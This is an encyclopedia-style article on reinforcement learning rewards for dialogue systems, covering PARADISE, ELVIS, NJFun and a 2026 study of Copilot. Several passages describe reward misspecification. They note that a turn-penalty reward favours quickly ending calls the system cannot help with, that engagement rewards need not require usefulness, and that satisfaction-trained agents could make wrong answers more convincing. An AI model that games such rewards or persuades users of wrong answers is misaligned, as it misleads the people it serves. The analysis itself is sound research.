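# Reinforcement learning and user-satisfaction objectives in dialogue systems and chatbots

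## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person by voice or text. Some perform tasks, such as giving bus times over the phone or booking a table through a voice assistant. Others, called social chatbots, offer conversation and company for their own sake. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained both types by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to behave in ways that increase its total reward.

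In chess, the rules supply the numerical reward by defining a win. Conversation has no such rules, so the builder of a dialogue system has to choose a reward. It can come from the system's records, a questionnaire, people paid to judge replies, or how long users keep talking. The choice drew wide attention with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer fits a model to human judgements of a chatbot's replies and then trains the chatbot to score well on that model. Builders of telephone agents had already been using callers' reactions to train their systems for years.

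### Inside a spoken dialogue system

Suppose somebody rings an information line in Cambridge and asks for an expensive restaurant with English food. A speech recogniser turns the sound into several guesses at the words, each with a confidence score. A language-understanding module extracts the food type (English) and the price range (expensive), and a state tracker adds these to a record of the call so far. Then a policy picks the next move, a language generator puts the move into a sentence, and a synthesiser speaks it. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) groups the tracker and the policy together as the dialogue manager. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes much the same chain for task systems in general, but leaves out the speech recogniser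 and synthesiser.

The dialogue manager chooses from a short menu of actions instead of composing sentences. In Casanueva and colleagues' systems, the menu has three actions for each slot, which is a detail the system has to fill in, such as the area of town. The system can request the slot's value, confirm it, or have the caller select between candidate values. Five more actions belong to no particular slot: offering a restaurant that fits, offering an alternative, giving a detail the caller wanted, asking whether there is anything more, and saying goodbye. With three slots, the system has 14 possible actions at every turn.

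Deciding when to confirm what a caller said is difficult because speech recognition makes mistakes. A dialogue manager that confirms everything wears callers out, but one that never confirms sends some of them to the wrong restaurant. Engineers used to handle such decisions with hand-written decision trees, which Casanueva and colleagues note scale badly to larger domains and cope poorly with recognition errors. Another approach is to train the manager to imitate collected conversations, but those conversations may not be good ones, and imitation ignores how a move affects the rest of the call.

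### State, action, policy and return

Reinforcement learning does take account of it. The usual frame is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions that follow one another. At each turn the conversation is in some state, which for the restaurant line might be: food type known, price range known, area unknown, nothing offered yet. The manager takes an action from its menu. The caller replies, the conversation moves to a new state, and the manager receives a reward. "Markov" refers to an assumption about that move: the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from earlier in the call that still matters must already stand in the state. (Since a recogniser can mishear, many systems use a partially observable version, the POMDP, and keep probabilities over the possible states.)

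A policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. Casanueva and colleagues write it as a function that gives, for each state and each action, the probability of taking that action there. The return is the sum of the rewards over one conversation:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , up to the last turn.

Here r₀ is the reward at the first turn, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Casanueva and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward of 20 at the end of a 12-turn call counts for about 17.9. The optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

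The return allows a program to learn from calls whose outcome appears only at the end. A question in the second turn may bring no immediate reward, but if calls that contain it tend to end well, its estimated value rises. Some algorithms estimate the expected return of each action in each state and favour the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy's parameters directly to increase the expected return.

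### The AT&T formulation

Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert were the first to formulate dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem. Levin and Pieraccini presented a stochastic model of dialogue at the Eurospeech conference in 1997. *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 1998), written at AT&T, then treated the design of a dialogue strategy (the paper's term for a policy) as an optimisation problem, which reinforcement learning was one way to solve.

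*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) claims that any dialogue system, even one written entirely by hand, is formally a sequential decision process with a state space, a set of actions and a strategy. The process becomes a Markov decision process (MDP) once the designer adds assumptions about the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for what happens along the way. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The objective is supposed to reflect whichever dimensions of a dialogue matter for the application. For example, the designer of a flight-booking line could assign a small cost to every question and a large one to a caller leaving without a flight. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) counts the 1997 paper among those whose main reward is task success, meaning whether users got what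 they asked for.

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert reported preliminary results from a first attempt at learning a strategy for an air travel information system. Their formulation has lasted better than the experiment. They said it offered objective evaluation together with automatic design and adaptation. It also shifted much of the designer's work from writing the strategy to writing the costs.

### Twenty minus the number of turns

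According to *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021), the most commonly adopted reward for task-oriented dialogue subtracts 1 for every turn and adds 20 at the end if the caller got the right information. Without discounting, a call of T turns scores 20 − T if it succeeds and −T if it fails. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) used this reward on a live telephone line in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

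If a system earns 20 points for a successful call and loses one point per turn, a successful call scores 14 if it takes 6 turns and 8 if it takes 12, while a failed call of 6 turns scores −6. In Casanueva and colleagues' simulated Cambridge restaurant task, a hand-written policy succeeded every time when there were no recognition errors and averaged 14.0, which implies an average of six turns per call.

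The reward gives 20 points for success and subtracts 1 for each turn, so an extra question raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose the recogniser may have heard either "Indian" or "Italian", and a confirming question would raise the chance of success from 80 to 95 per cent. The question loses 1 point for the extra turn and gains 0.15 × 20 = 3. If the recogniser is nearly certain and the question would raise the chance only from 98 to 99 per cent, it gains just 0.2, so the system does better not to ask. The rule "confirm when in doubt" follows from the reward, so nobody has to write it. Ultes's simulations fit this. Policies he trained on this reward averaged 5.8 turns a call when the simulator passed on the user's meaning intact and 8.2 at an error rate of 30 per cent, although repeats after a misunderstanding would also lengthen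 calls.

Because the reward trades success against call length, a slow success can score lower than a quick failure. Casanueva and colleagues cut calls off at 25 turns, and a success at that limit scores −5, lower than a failure after four turns. A dialogue manager that is unlikely to help the caller therefore scores best by ending the call quickly.

The practice of designing rewards by hand continued after the telephone systems. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023) notes that most work on task-oriented dialogue still uses a hand-made reward based on whether the system reaches the goal. *PARL-MT* (2025), which trains language models to call software functions over several turns, adds credit for well-formed output and valid function calls and subtracts a fixed penalty for each action to keep the run short.

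### What the reward settles and what the algorithm settles

The optimal policy is defined by the reward and the users' behaviour, not by the learning algorithm. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) points out that changing the reward function changes which policy is optimal, whereas reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during the dialogue in a restricted mathematical form, can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

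The choice of algorithm still matters. Casanueva and colleagues kept the 20-minus-turns reward fixed and compared four learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks in which the user wanted a restaurant or a laptop. After 4,000 training conversations, the average success rate ranged from 48.6 per cent for the weakest algorithm to 80.7 per cent for the strongest, GP-SARSA, which estimates the value of actions and tracks how uncertain its estimates are. The hand-written policy beat them all with 92.1 per cent. All four algorithms were trained towards the same goal of short, successful conversations, so the large gaps between them reflect how well each learned to reach it.

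Ultes and Rojas-Barahona ran the opposite comparison. Both kept GP-SARSA as the learner and changed the reward, putting an estimate of the user's satisfaction where the success term had been:

R = 5 × (q − 1) − T

where q is the estimated quality of the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. The best rating brings in 20, just as success did. The ranking of calls can still change. A failed call of 6 turns with a rating of 4 scores 9, while a successful call of 12 turns scores 8 even with the top rating.

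In Ultes's simulations across five domains without recognition errors, the standard reward and the satisfaction reward both led to success in 98 per cent of calls. Estimated satisfaction rose only from 3.31 to 3.48 when he trained for it, and that rise is weak evidence because the same estimator supplied the reward and measured the result, and no humans took part. Rojas-Barahona found a bigger effect, also with simulated users. On a bus-timetable task with six constraints, success over three runs was 81 per cent with the standard reward and 97 per cent with the satisfaction reward. But when she applied her satisfaction estimator, which had learned from the text of bus enquiries, to the Cambridge restaurant task, success was 44 per cent, against 99 per cent for the same learner with the standard reward.

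Changing the reward can do anything from almost nothing to ruining the system. Where it did almost nothing, the two rewards were similar. Both penalized every turn, and Ultes says builders originally adopted task success because it correlates with user satisfaction.

### Five things a builder can measure

The task-success signal has an objective and a subjective version, which can disagree. The objective version compares the system's records with the user's goal, and the subjective version asks the user whether the conversation succeeded. Su and colleagues give the example of a paid tester told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The tester got the restaurant and the phone number, forgot about the address, thanked the system and said goodbye. The call failed by the objective measure but succeeded by the tester's own account. The objective version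 is mostly unavailable outside the laboratory because nobody knows a real caller's goal. The subjective version is also hard to collect, since Su and colleagues report that crowd workers often answer inaccurately and real callers are often unwilling to stay on the line to answer.

Conversation length is easy to record because the system only has to count its own turns, but the count doesn't measure whether those turns helped the user.

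User satisfaction is the user's own rating of a conversation, usually from a questionnaire. It reflects things that a success flag misses, such as five misunderstandings in a call that ended well. Ultes argues that it also better predicts whether someone will use the system again. Individual ratings vary a lot, so he trained his estimator on expert ratings instead. Three experts rated the quality of the conversation at each turn in 200 recorded calls to a Pittsburgh bus line, and the median of their ratings became the label.

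Approval is an explicit judgement that a reply or a conversation is good, or better than another. It overlaps with satisfaction, but the judge may be a paid rater who never took part, and may be judging only a single reply. *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser* (2021) describes a system with real users that used both approval and task success. Users scored each reply between −1 and 1 during the conversation, and at the end the system received 20 for success or 0 for failure, minus 1 for every turn. The users' scores were used for reward shaping, which in principle speeds up learning while what counts as a good conversation still depends on success and length.

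Engagement is how much people use a system, measured in turns, time or return visits. It is measured from behaviour, not opinions, which makes the data plentiful and easy to collect but also makes engagement different from satisfaction and approval. A caller who gets a phone number in three turns and hangs up is satisfied but barely engaged. Someone who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot is very engaged but may not approve of any of its replies. If Ultes is right that satisfied users come back, return visits reflect satisfaction better than the number of turns does.

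### The sign on length

The reward for task systems penalizes length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption that a shorter dialogue is better. Calls to a restaurant phone line provide some evidence for this. When Su and colleagues plotted 650 recorded calls, the successful ones averaged fewer than 10 turns, and the failures that ran past 15 turns formed a separate cluster. Long calls on that line usually meant that something had gone wrong.

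For a social chatbot, more turns raise the reward instead of lowering it. Gao and colleagues list the reward for a task system as its success rate, with as few turns as possible, and the reward for a chitchat system as engagement. They measure engagement in conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between chatbot and user in one session. Ranking the three calls by number of turns alone now puts the 12-turn call first and leaves the 6-turn success and the 6-turn failure tied, because the number of turns doesn't measure what the caller got.

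The value of the confirming question also changes when the reward is the number of turns. Under the standard reward, asking it subtracted 1, so it was worthwhile only if it raised the probability of success by at least five percentage points. Now it adds 1 whenever the user answers, even if it makes success no more likely. The only constraint is that a tiresome question may make the user leave, which forfeits all the turns that would have followed. A chatbot that maximises turns therefore has to be tolerable to talk to, but it doesn't have to be useful.

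Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards seem contradictory, but argue that whether they conflict depends on the time horizon. Their example is Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce, which also has skills for answering questions and completing tasks. Completing a task in fewer turns shortens the current session, but they argue that it also makes the chatbot more trustworthy and strengthens the user's bond with it, which raises the expected number of turns in the long run. Designers cannot test this claim about user behavior by counting turns only within a single session.

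## The PARADISE satisfaction model and the ELVIS e-mail agent (1997–2000)

A reward of 20 points for success, minus 1 per turn, is based on a guess about how much callers mind longer calls. In the late 1990s, Marilyn Walker and her colleagues at AT&T tried to replace such guesses with estimates. They asked callers how satisfied they were, then used statistics to find which features of the calls were associated with their answers.

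Walker had wanted a reward for dialogue since her 1993 doctoral thesis. By her own account, she was the first to propose reinforcement learning for choosing dialogue strategies in that thesis, four years before Levin and Pieraccini's model, though her experiments used simulated agents. The obvious candidates for the reward were satisfaction, task completion and the caller's effort, but she thought none was enough alone. Callers who have to confirm every utterance work harder and like the system less, but they don't necessarily complete more tasks, and callers can enjoy talking to a system that doesn't help them.

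*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), short for "PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation", was at first only a method for comparing dialogue systems. It takes user satisfaction as the goal and assumes that satisfaction depends on task success and the costs of the conversation. It weights these factors by regression on users' questionnaire answers.

### Scoring success and cost

Walker and colleagues represent the task as a table of attributes and values, which are the facts that the caller and system have to exchange. Their simplified train timetable task has four attributes: the departure city and the arrival city (each Milan, Rome, Turin or Trento), morning or evening, and the time of the train. The caller supplies the first three and the system supplies the time. Each test caller gets a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, so the experimenter knows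 the four correct values in advance and can compare them with the values exchanged by the end of the call. The resulting score does not depend on how the caller and system arrived at those values.

The example uses two agents that Danieli and Gerbino compared in 1995. Agent A checks what it heard with yes-or-no questions. Agent B puts its guess into the next question, such as by asking when the caller wants to leave Merano, and relies on the caller to object if the guess is wrong. They found that A completed more transactions but its conversations were about twice as long, and they had no way to weigh completion against length.

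To show how PARADISE would settle it, Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 calls to each agent. That gives 400 values per agent, of which A got 318 right and B got 236. Some of those matches could be luck, particularly where there are few values to choose from, so they correct for chance with the kappa statistic:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the scenario, 0.795 for agent A and 0.59 for agent B. P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Walker and colleagues estimate it by squaring each value's share of all the values in the scenarios and adding up the squares, which gives 0.079 for both agents. Kappa is then 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

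Kappa corrects for chance agreement so that systems with tasks of different difficulty can be compared, but the correction depends on how the attributes are tabulated. A single table for all four attributes allows for confusions that rarely happen, such as mistaking "Milan" for "morning", and so understates chance agreement. On the departure city alone, A's chance agreement is 0.265 and its kappa drops to 0.70.

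Costs are anything a designer wants less of. Some measure efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the time taken. Others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings. In the paper's sample calls, the conversation with A takes 23 utterances, 10 of which are repairs. The conversation with B takes 10 utterances, one of which counts as half a repair because it also tells the system that the caller wants to travel in the evening.

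### Fitting the weights

Kappa runs up to 1 and utterances run into the dozens, so before combining them Walker and colleagues put every measure on a common scale. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, an operation they write as N. With a mean of 38.6 utterances and a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances becomes −0.83. The performance of a conversation is then

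Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

where cᵢ stands for each cost, wᵢ for its weight and α for the weight on task success. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that best predict the callers' satisfaction scores. Any factor that makes no significant difference comes out, and a second regression fits the rest.

The worked example has 16 imaginary callers, eight for each agent, with satisfaction scores from 1 to 6. The number of utterances dropped out, partly because it was nearly redundant with the number of repairs (the two correlated at 0.91). That left

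Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Both sample calls ended with all four values right, and this perfect success contributes 0.29 to each score. The call to A had 10 repairs, fewer than the average of 18.5, which adds 0.54 and brings its score to 0.83. The call to B had half a repair, which adds 1.14 and brings its score to 1.43. The imaginary callers had rated the calls 4 and 6, respectively.

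Across all 16 callers, A averages −0.44 and B averages 0.44. B scores higher despite getting fewer values right because repairs are weighted almost twice as heavily as success. The difference is significant only at the 7 per cent level, which Walker and colleagues call a trend. Kappa and repairs together explain 92 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, but this is not evidence about real callers, since the data were invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

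Two features made the method attractive for training as well as evaluation. Once a designer has the weights, the logs are enough to predict satisfaction without further questionnaires. The formula can also score part of a call. Walker and colleagues used it to compare the two agents' ways of repairing a misheard departure city. A's way scored −0.28 and B's 0.45, so they concluded that an agent with both available should use B's. They assumed that weights fitted to whole calls also hold for parts of calls, and said this assumption should be tested.

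### An agent that read e-mail over the telephone

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), Walker, Litman and colleagues applied the method to two real systems: ELVIS, which gave callers access to their e-mail, and TOOT, which looked up Amtrak train times. They fitted a performance function for each, using the same measures on both to see which factors carried over from one task to the other. They also proposed feeding the function's output back to the agent so that it could improve with experience.

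In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) used reinforcement learning to choose dialogue strategies for ELVIS. Most of what ELVIS said was fixed, and Walker wrote alternatives only for three situations where the best behaviour wasn't obvious.

| Situation | Alternatives | Selected by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the call | ELVIS tells the caller what to say and asks for one item at a time; or the caller leads and ELVIS steps in when there is trouble | ELVIS leads |
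| Several messages match a request | List them and read the first; only list them; list them and explain how to pick one | List them and read the first |
| Summarising a folder | Give sender and subject; give one of the two, depending on the folder; ask the caller which | Sender and subject early in the call, one of the two later |

When the caller leads, a request like "Read me my messages from Kim" reaches the right message in two utterances, compared with four when the system leads. But speech recognition is harder when callers can say anything.

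To collect training data, Walker had 73 people make three calls each, 219 in all. Each call had two errands, such as finding out where a meeting was and then what number to reach a colleague on. ELVIS chose among its alternatives at random. Afterwards the callers wrote down on a web form what they had found out, said whether they thought they had completed the task, and answered a satisfaction questionnaire. It asked, among other things, whether the voice was easy to understand, whether ELVIS understood them, whether the pace was right, and whether they would use the service regularly when away from their desks. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added them up. (She lists nine questions, though the range she gives for the total, 8 to 40, fits eight.)

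The regression gave

Performance = 0.27 · Comp + 0.54 · MRS − 0.09 · BargeIn% + 0.15 · Rejection%

Comp is whether the caller reported completing the task, and MRS is a recognition score based on how much of the caller's meaning ELVIS understood. BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. Together the four measures explained 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. In a cross-validation, Walker fitted the weights on 90 per cent of the calls, and they explained 38 per cent of the variance in the rest. The fitted function left out the number of turns and the elapsed time.

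### Learning from 219 calls

Every training call now had a predicted satisfaction score, and Walker used that score as the reward at the end of the call, with a reward of zero at every earlier step. To spread the final reward back over the choices that led to it, she calculated the value U of each action a in each state Sᵢ:

U(a, Sᵢ) = R(a, Sᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · max U(a′, Sⱼ)

R is the immediate reward, Mᵢⱼ is the probability that action a leads from state i to state j, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available in state j. Walker estimated the probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another in the logged calls. She then used value iteration, recalculating all the values repeatedly until the changes fell below 5 per cent of the range of performance scores. The policy takes the highest-valued action in each state.

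This works on 219 calls only if there are few states. The variables ELVIS used to run a conversation have 110,592 possible combinations of values. For learning, Walker kept four of them: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, who was leading the conversation, how far the caller had got with the tasks, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarise messages. That cut the problem to 18 states, which still allow 1,062,882 policies.

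She tested the learned policy on six people who had never used ELVIS, but changed it to always give the shorter summary, because outside an experiment ELVIS had no way of tracking how far callers had got with their tasks. Satisfaction averaged 31.7 over the 18 test calls, against 27.5 in training, a significant difference (p = .047). The share of calls in which people reported completing the task rose from 85 to 94 per cent.

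By 2000, a working telephone agent had a policy trained on a prediction of how satisfied its users would say they were. According to Walker, Biermann and Long had also planned to train on human reactions in a 1996 proposal for a programming tutor. The tutor's reward would be the time students took to respond, on the assumption that a slow response meant a heavy mental load. Levin's group had trained on simulated users.

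Walker learned the reward by regression instead of choosing a success bonus by hand, and this mattered for the result. In the training calls that ELVIS led, callers reported success 87 per cent of the time and satisfaction averaged 28.9, against 80 per cent and 25.0 when callers led. But the calls that ELVIS led were longer, at 24.2 system turns against 21.2. A reward of 20 for success minus 1 per turn would have averaged −6.8 for the calls ELVIS led and −5.2 for the calls callers led, so it would have favoured the style that people liked less. A success bonus above about 43 points would have reversed that order.

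The gain was measured against a weak baseline, because the training calls mixed good alternatives with bad ones by design. The training calls that ELVIS led already averaged 28.9, so the reading and summarising choices and luck account for only the other 2.8 points, and that figure is based on six people. The function doesn't explain the gain very well either. Recognition, which has the largest weight, didn't improve (0.82 in training, 0.81 in the test), and interruptions, which have a negative weight, rose from 3.7 per call to 7.8. Only reported completion clearly improved. Walker acknowledged that an ordinary controlled experiment could have compared so few strategies, and said she wanted to find out whether the method was feasible. The AT&T group was by then preparing a larger trial with NJFun, a guide to activities in New Jersey.

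### Objections to the regression

Walker and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The performance function adds up its factors, which assumes that each contributes independently of the others. Kappa counts matched values, so a better answer, such as an express train when a slow one would also have met the request, scores no higher. They also warned against applying a function to another system or task before researchers had fitted many such functions and seen which factors recur.

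Walker's cross-validation partly addresses that last worry, since the ELVIS weights held up on calls left out of the fit. But those calls came from the same pool of novices doing the same tasks with small mailboxes, and she expected that their preferences might change as they got used to the system. Later work suggests this concern was reasonable. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a study of a commercial voice assistant, reports that earlier attempts to predict people's ratings of whole conversations did not generalise to different groups of users. The study therefore collected 1,042 ratings from both novices and experienced users.

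Overlap between the predictors is a harder problem. The rate of rejections has a positive weight in the ELVIS function, probably because Walker also used rejections to calculate the recognition score. The two terms therefore share information, and the regression divided it between them oddly. It is less likely that callers were happier when ELVIS told them more often that it hadn't understood. A function with overlapping predictors can still predict satisfaction well, but its individual weights don't reliably show how each predictor affects satisfaction. A learner that could choose when to reject an utterance would have been rewarded for rejecting more often. ELVIS couldn't make that choice because Walker had fixed how it handled rejections.

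*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2006 article on PARADISE by Hajdinjak and Mihelič for the warning that, when predictors correlate strongly, small measurement errors can lead to large changes in the weights. The usual remedy is to drop one predictor from each correlated pair. The PARADISE analysis had already done this informally when it dropped the number of utterances and kept repairs.

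The predictors and the questionnaire overlap in a similar way. Callers were asked whether ELVIS understood what they said and whether the message was easy to find. Their answers are close to being their own ratings of recognition and task completion, the two largest terms in the function. Some of the 39 per cent is therefore agreement between two measurements of the same thing. The questionnaire total combines these answers with opinions about the synthetic voice and touch-tone voicemail. Adding up the answers also gives each question equal weight, which is another guess about what callers care about.

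### PARADISE applied to a coding assistant in 2026

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues presented their study at the dialogue research conference SIGDIAL in 2026, and say they know of no earlier use of PARADISE on a system built on a large language model. They studied non-functional requirements (NFRs), which are properties a whole program should have, such as keeping medical records intact. They derived 148 NFRs from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and hired 49 programmers to check them against iTrust, a medical-records program made for teaching.

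Each programmer read ten requirements and asked GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-max, whether the code met each one, why, and where in the code. They rated each of the three answers from 1 to 4 and filled in a questionnaire adapted from PARADISE. Excluding 15 participants for failed attention checks or unusable conversations left 34 conversations with 406 turns. Two experts had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

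The programmers agreed with Copilot's verdict on whether the code met the requirement 91 per cent of the time, and with its reasoning and its code locations 94 per cent of the time. Measured against the experts, the verdicts had an F1 score of 0.381. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of answers given that were right, with recall, the share of right answers that were given. Picking at random among the four possible verdicts would score about 0.25.) The code locations scored 0.203, which seems too high given the reported average precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142. An average of F1 scores can't exceed the midpoint of those two figures unless it covers a different set of requirements.

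The conference slides by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues include one of these mistakes. The system was required to have procedures for creating passwords, but Copilot cited a file that resets them, and the participant marked "strongly agree".

The researchers then fitted a PARADISE function to 32 of the conversations, leaving out two outliers. They started from 21 possible predictors and removed the least significant one at a time until three were left:

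N(satisfaction) = −0.583 · N(words per response) − 0.485 · N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 · N(proactive turns)

Proactive turns are those in which the assistant takes the initiative. Task success, measured as the sum of the scores against the experts' answers, was the last predictor eliminated, at p = .134. According to the slides, whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction. The statistics do not support so strong a conclusion, because a p-value of .134 from 32 conversations is compatible with a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. The study also had a very large number of predictors for its sample size. The models at the start of the elimination explained about 73 per cent of the variance, but 21 random predictors would be expected to explain about 68 per cent with 32 conversations.

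The weight on information-giving turns has the same overlap problem. Of the 406 turns, 370 carried that label, and the number of these turns had a 0.98 correlation with the total number of turns, so the researchers dropped the turn count. The slides present the weight as a warning against giving people too much information, but it could equally mean that people were less satisfied after long conversations, as builders of telephone systems had always assumed.

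The gap between agreement and accuracy is the more worrying result, and it doesn't depend on the regression. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against using their function to train an agent because it could make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. They didn't train one, so this is a prediction.

ELVIS had already relied on users' judgment in a similar way. Its callers wrote down what they had found out, so Walker could have checked their success against the facts. She instead used their own belief that they had succeeded, because some of her group's earlier results had shown that belief predicted satisfaction better. For e-mail this was probably harmless, since a caller who hears a meeting's time and room knows that they have the information they called for. The programmers asking about HIPAA had little way of knowing whether they had succeeded, and later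 systems that learned their reward from users' verdicts also depended on whether users could tell.

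## NJFun, a telephone guide that learned from its callers (2000–2002)

The AT&T group's larger trial was NJFun, an experimental telephone guide to places to visit in New Jersey. Satinder Singh, Diane Litman, Michael Kearns and Marilyn Walker built it to find out whether a few hundred calls from people were enough to improve a working system. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman et al., 2002) gives the fullest account. ELVIS had picked among a few styles of conversation, but NJFun had a choice at almost every step, so it had far too many possible policies to compare one by one.

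Callers used NJFun to find an activity, such as a museum or a winery, in a particular town at a particular time of day. NJFun asked for the activity first, then the town, then the time, and asked for each at most twice. It then searched a database of 149 entries (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000, *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*). If it failed to get one of the three details, it left that detail open and offered the caller every match.

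### The two decisions left to learning

The first decision was who should take the initiative. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" and let callers say everything at once, or it could ask them to name an activity from a list. Each question was paired with a grammar, the range of phrases the speech recogniser could accept. An open question needed a broad grammar, which made mistakes more likely, while a narrow question with a narrow grammar was safer but ignored anything extra the caller said. When NJFun repeated a question, it could also combine a narrow question with a broad grammar, which Singh and colleagues call mixed initiative. It always used a narrow question for the time of day, because by then the caller had nothing else to add.

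The second decision was whether to confirm a detail ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on. Designers disagreed about both decisions. Some callers liked even unnecessary confirmations, which reassured them that the system was following.

The group set everything else by hand. In Levin's simulations the learner could say goodbye in its first turn, but NJFun's designers ruled out such moves in advance. They also worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller, because the system would choose at random during training.

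### Seven features and 62 states

NJFun used 14 variables to run a call. Distinguishing more states leaves fewer training calls for each one, so the designers wrote a procedure that reduced the 14 variables to seven features for learning.

| Feature | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Greet | 0, 1 | Whether NJFun has greeted the caller |
| Attribute | 1 to 4 | Working on the activity, the town or the time, or finished |
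| Confidence | 0 to 4 | Low, medium or high recogniser confidence; 3 if the caller has confirmed the value, 4 if the caller has rejected it |
| Value | 0, 1 | Whether NJFun has a value for the current attribute |
| Tries | 0 to 2 | How often it has asked for that attribute |
| Grammar | 0, 1 | Broad or narrow grammar for the latest answer |
| History | 0, 1 | Trouble with earlier attributes, or none |

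These values had 960 combinations, but only 62 could occur in a call. In 20 of those states, the next move was obvious. In each of the other 42, NJFun could choose between two actions, which makes 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

### Estimating an MDP from random calls

In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project phoned NJFun from their offices. Each had the same six tasks, such as finding an evening cruise from Cape May. Together they completed 311 calls. Whenever NJFun reached one of the 42 choice states, it picked one of the two actions at random. It began 155 calls with the narrow greeting and 156 with the open one.

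Each call received a reward of 1 if NJFun had searched the database for exactly the activity, town and time in the errand, and −1 otherwise. All earlier steps received 0. The group then estimated an MDP by counting:

P(s′ | s, a) = (times that action a in state s led to state s′) / (times that NJFun took a in s)

The expected reward of each action is likewise an average over the calls. The group used these estimates to compute each action's value, called its Q-value, by value iteration, as Walker had done for ELVIS. They left out the discount factor because it made no difference to the policy. A Q-value is therefore the expected final reward, which equals 2p − 1 if p is the chance of completing the task. For example, a Q-value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of success.

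Random choices made this possible, because if NJFun had always confirmed the town, the logs would contain no evidence of what happens when it doesn't. Because the method evaluates single actions, every call provides evidence about each state it passes through, whatever NJFun did elsewhere in the call. At the time, researchers usually built a few complete systems and compared them, so a call to one gave no information about the others.

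### From a state to an action

In one of the group's sample calls, which used the learned policy, the caller's task was to find a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. After NJFun's open greeting, the caller gave all three details in one sentence. The recogniser garbled the sentence but picked out all three correctly.

NJFun was now in the state 1 1 2 1 0 0 0. It had greeted the caller and obtained a value for the activity with high confidence. It had not had to repeat the question, the grammar was broad, and the activity was the first attribute, so there was no earlier one that could have gone well. NJFun could ask the caller to confirm the activity or say nothing and go on to the town. In training it had chosen between these at random. Confirming leads to a state in which the caller has said either yes or no, while saying nothing leads straight to the town. The calculation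 gave the higher value to saying nothing, so NJFun didn't ask the caller to confirm the winery.

The next state differed only in that NJFun was working on the town and the history was good. Confidence was again high, but this time NJFun asked the caller to confirm the town, and it did the same for the time of day. The caller said yes twice, heard about one winery and rated the call "good". A designer probably would not have thought to confirm the town and time but not the activity. The model does not include a reason for this pattern, only a record of which choices tended to precede a completed task.

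One training call shows the risk of not checking. A caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope and the recogniser returned a zoo, again with high confidence. NJFun happened to ask the caller to confirm, and the caller corrected it. In *NJFun*, Litman, Singh and colleagues place this call in the same state as the winery call. By their definitions it belongs in the neighbouring state, because it opened with the narrow greeting and so used the narrow grammar. The distinction matters because NJFun could learn a different action for each state.

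Overall, the learned policy opened with the broad question and gave the caller less freedom when it had to ask again. When it repeated a question, it used the narrow grammar for the activity and mostly the broad one for the town. It asked for confirmation mainly when confidence was low, with a threshold that varied by attribute, grammar and history. In several states the two actions were exactly tied, so NJFun kept choosing between them at random.

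### What happened on new callers

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the version with the learned policy. They had the same six errands.

| Measure | Training | Learned policy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand completed exactly (−1 or 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | .059 |
| Partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | .029 |
| Accuracy of the database query (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | .038 |
| Caller's verdict (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 |
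| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
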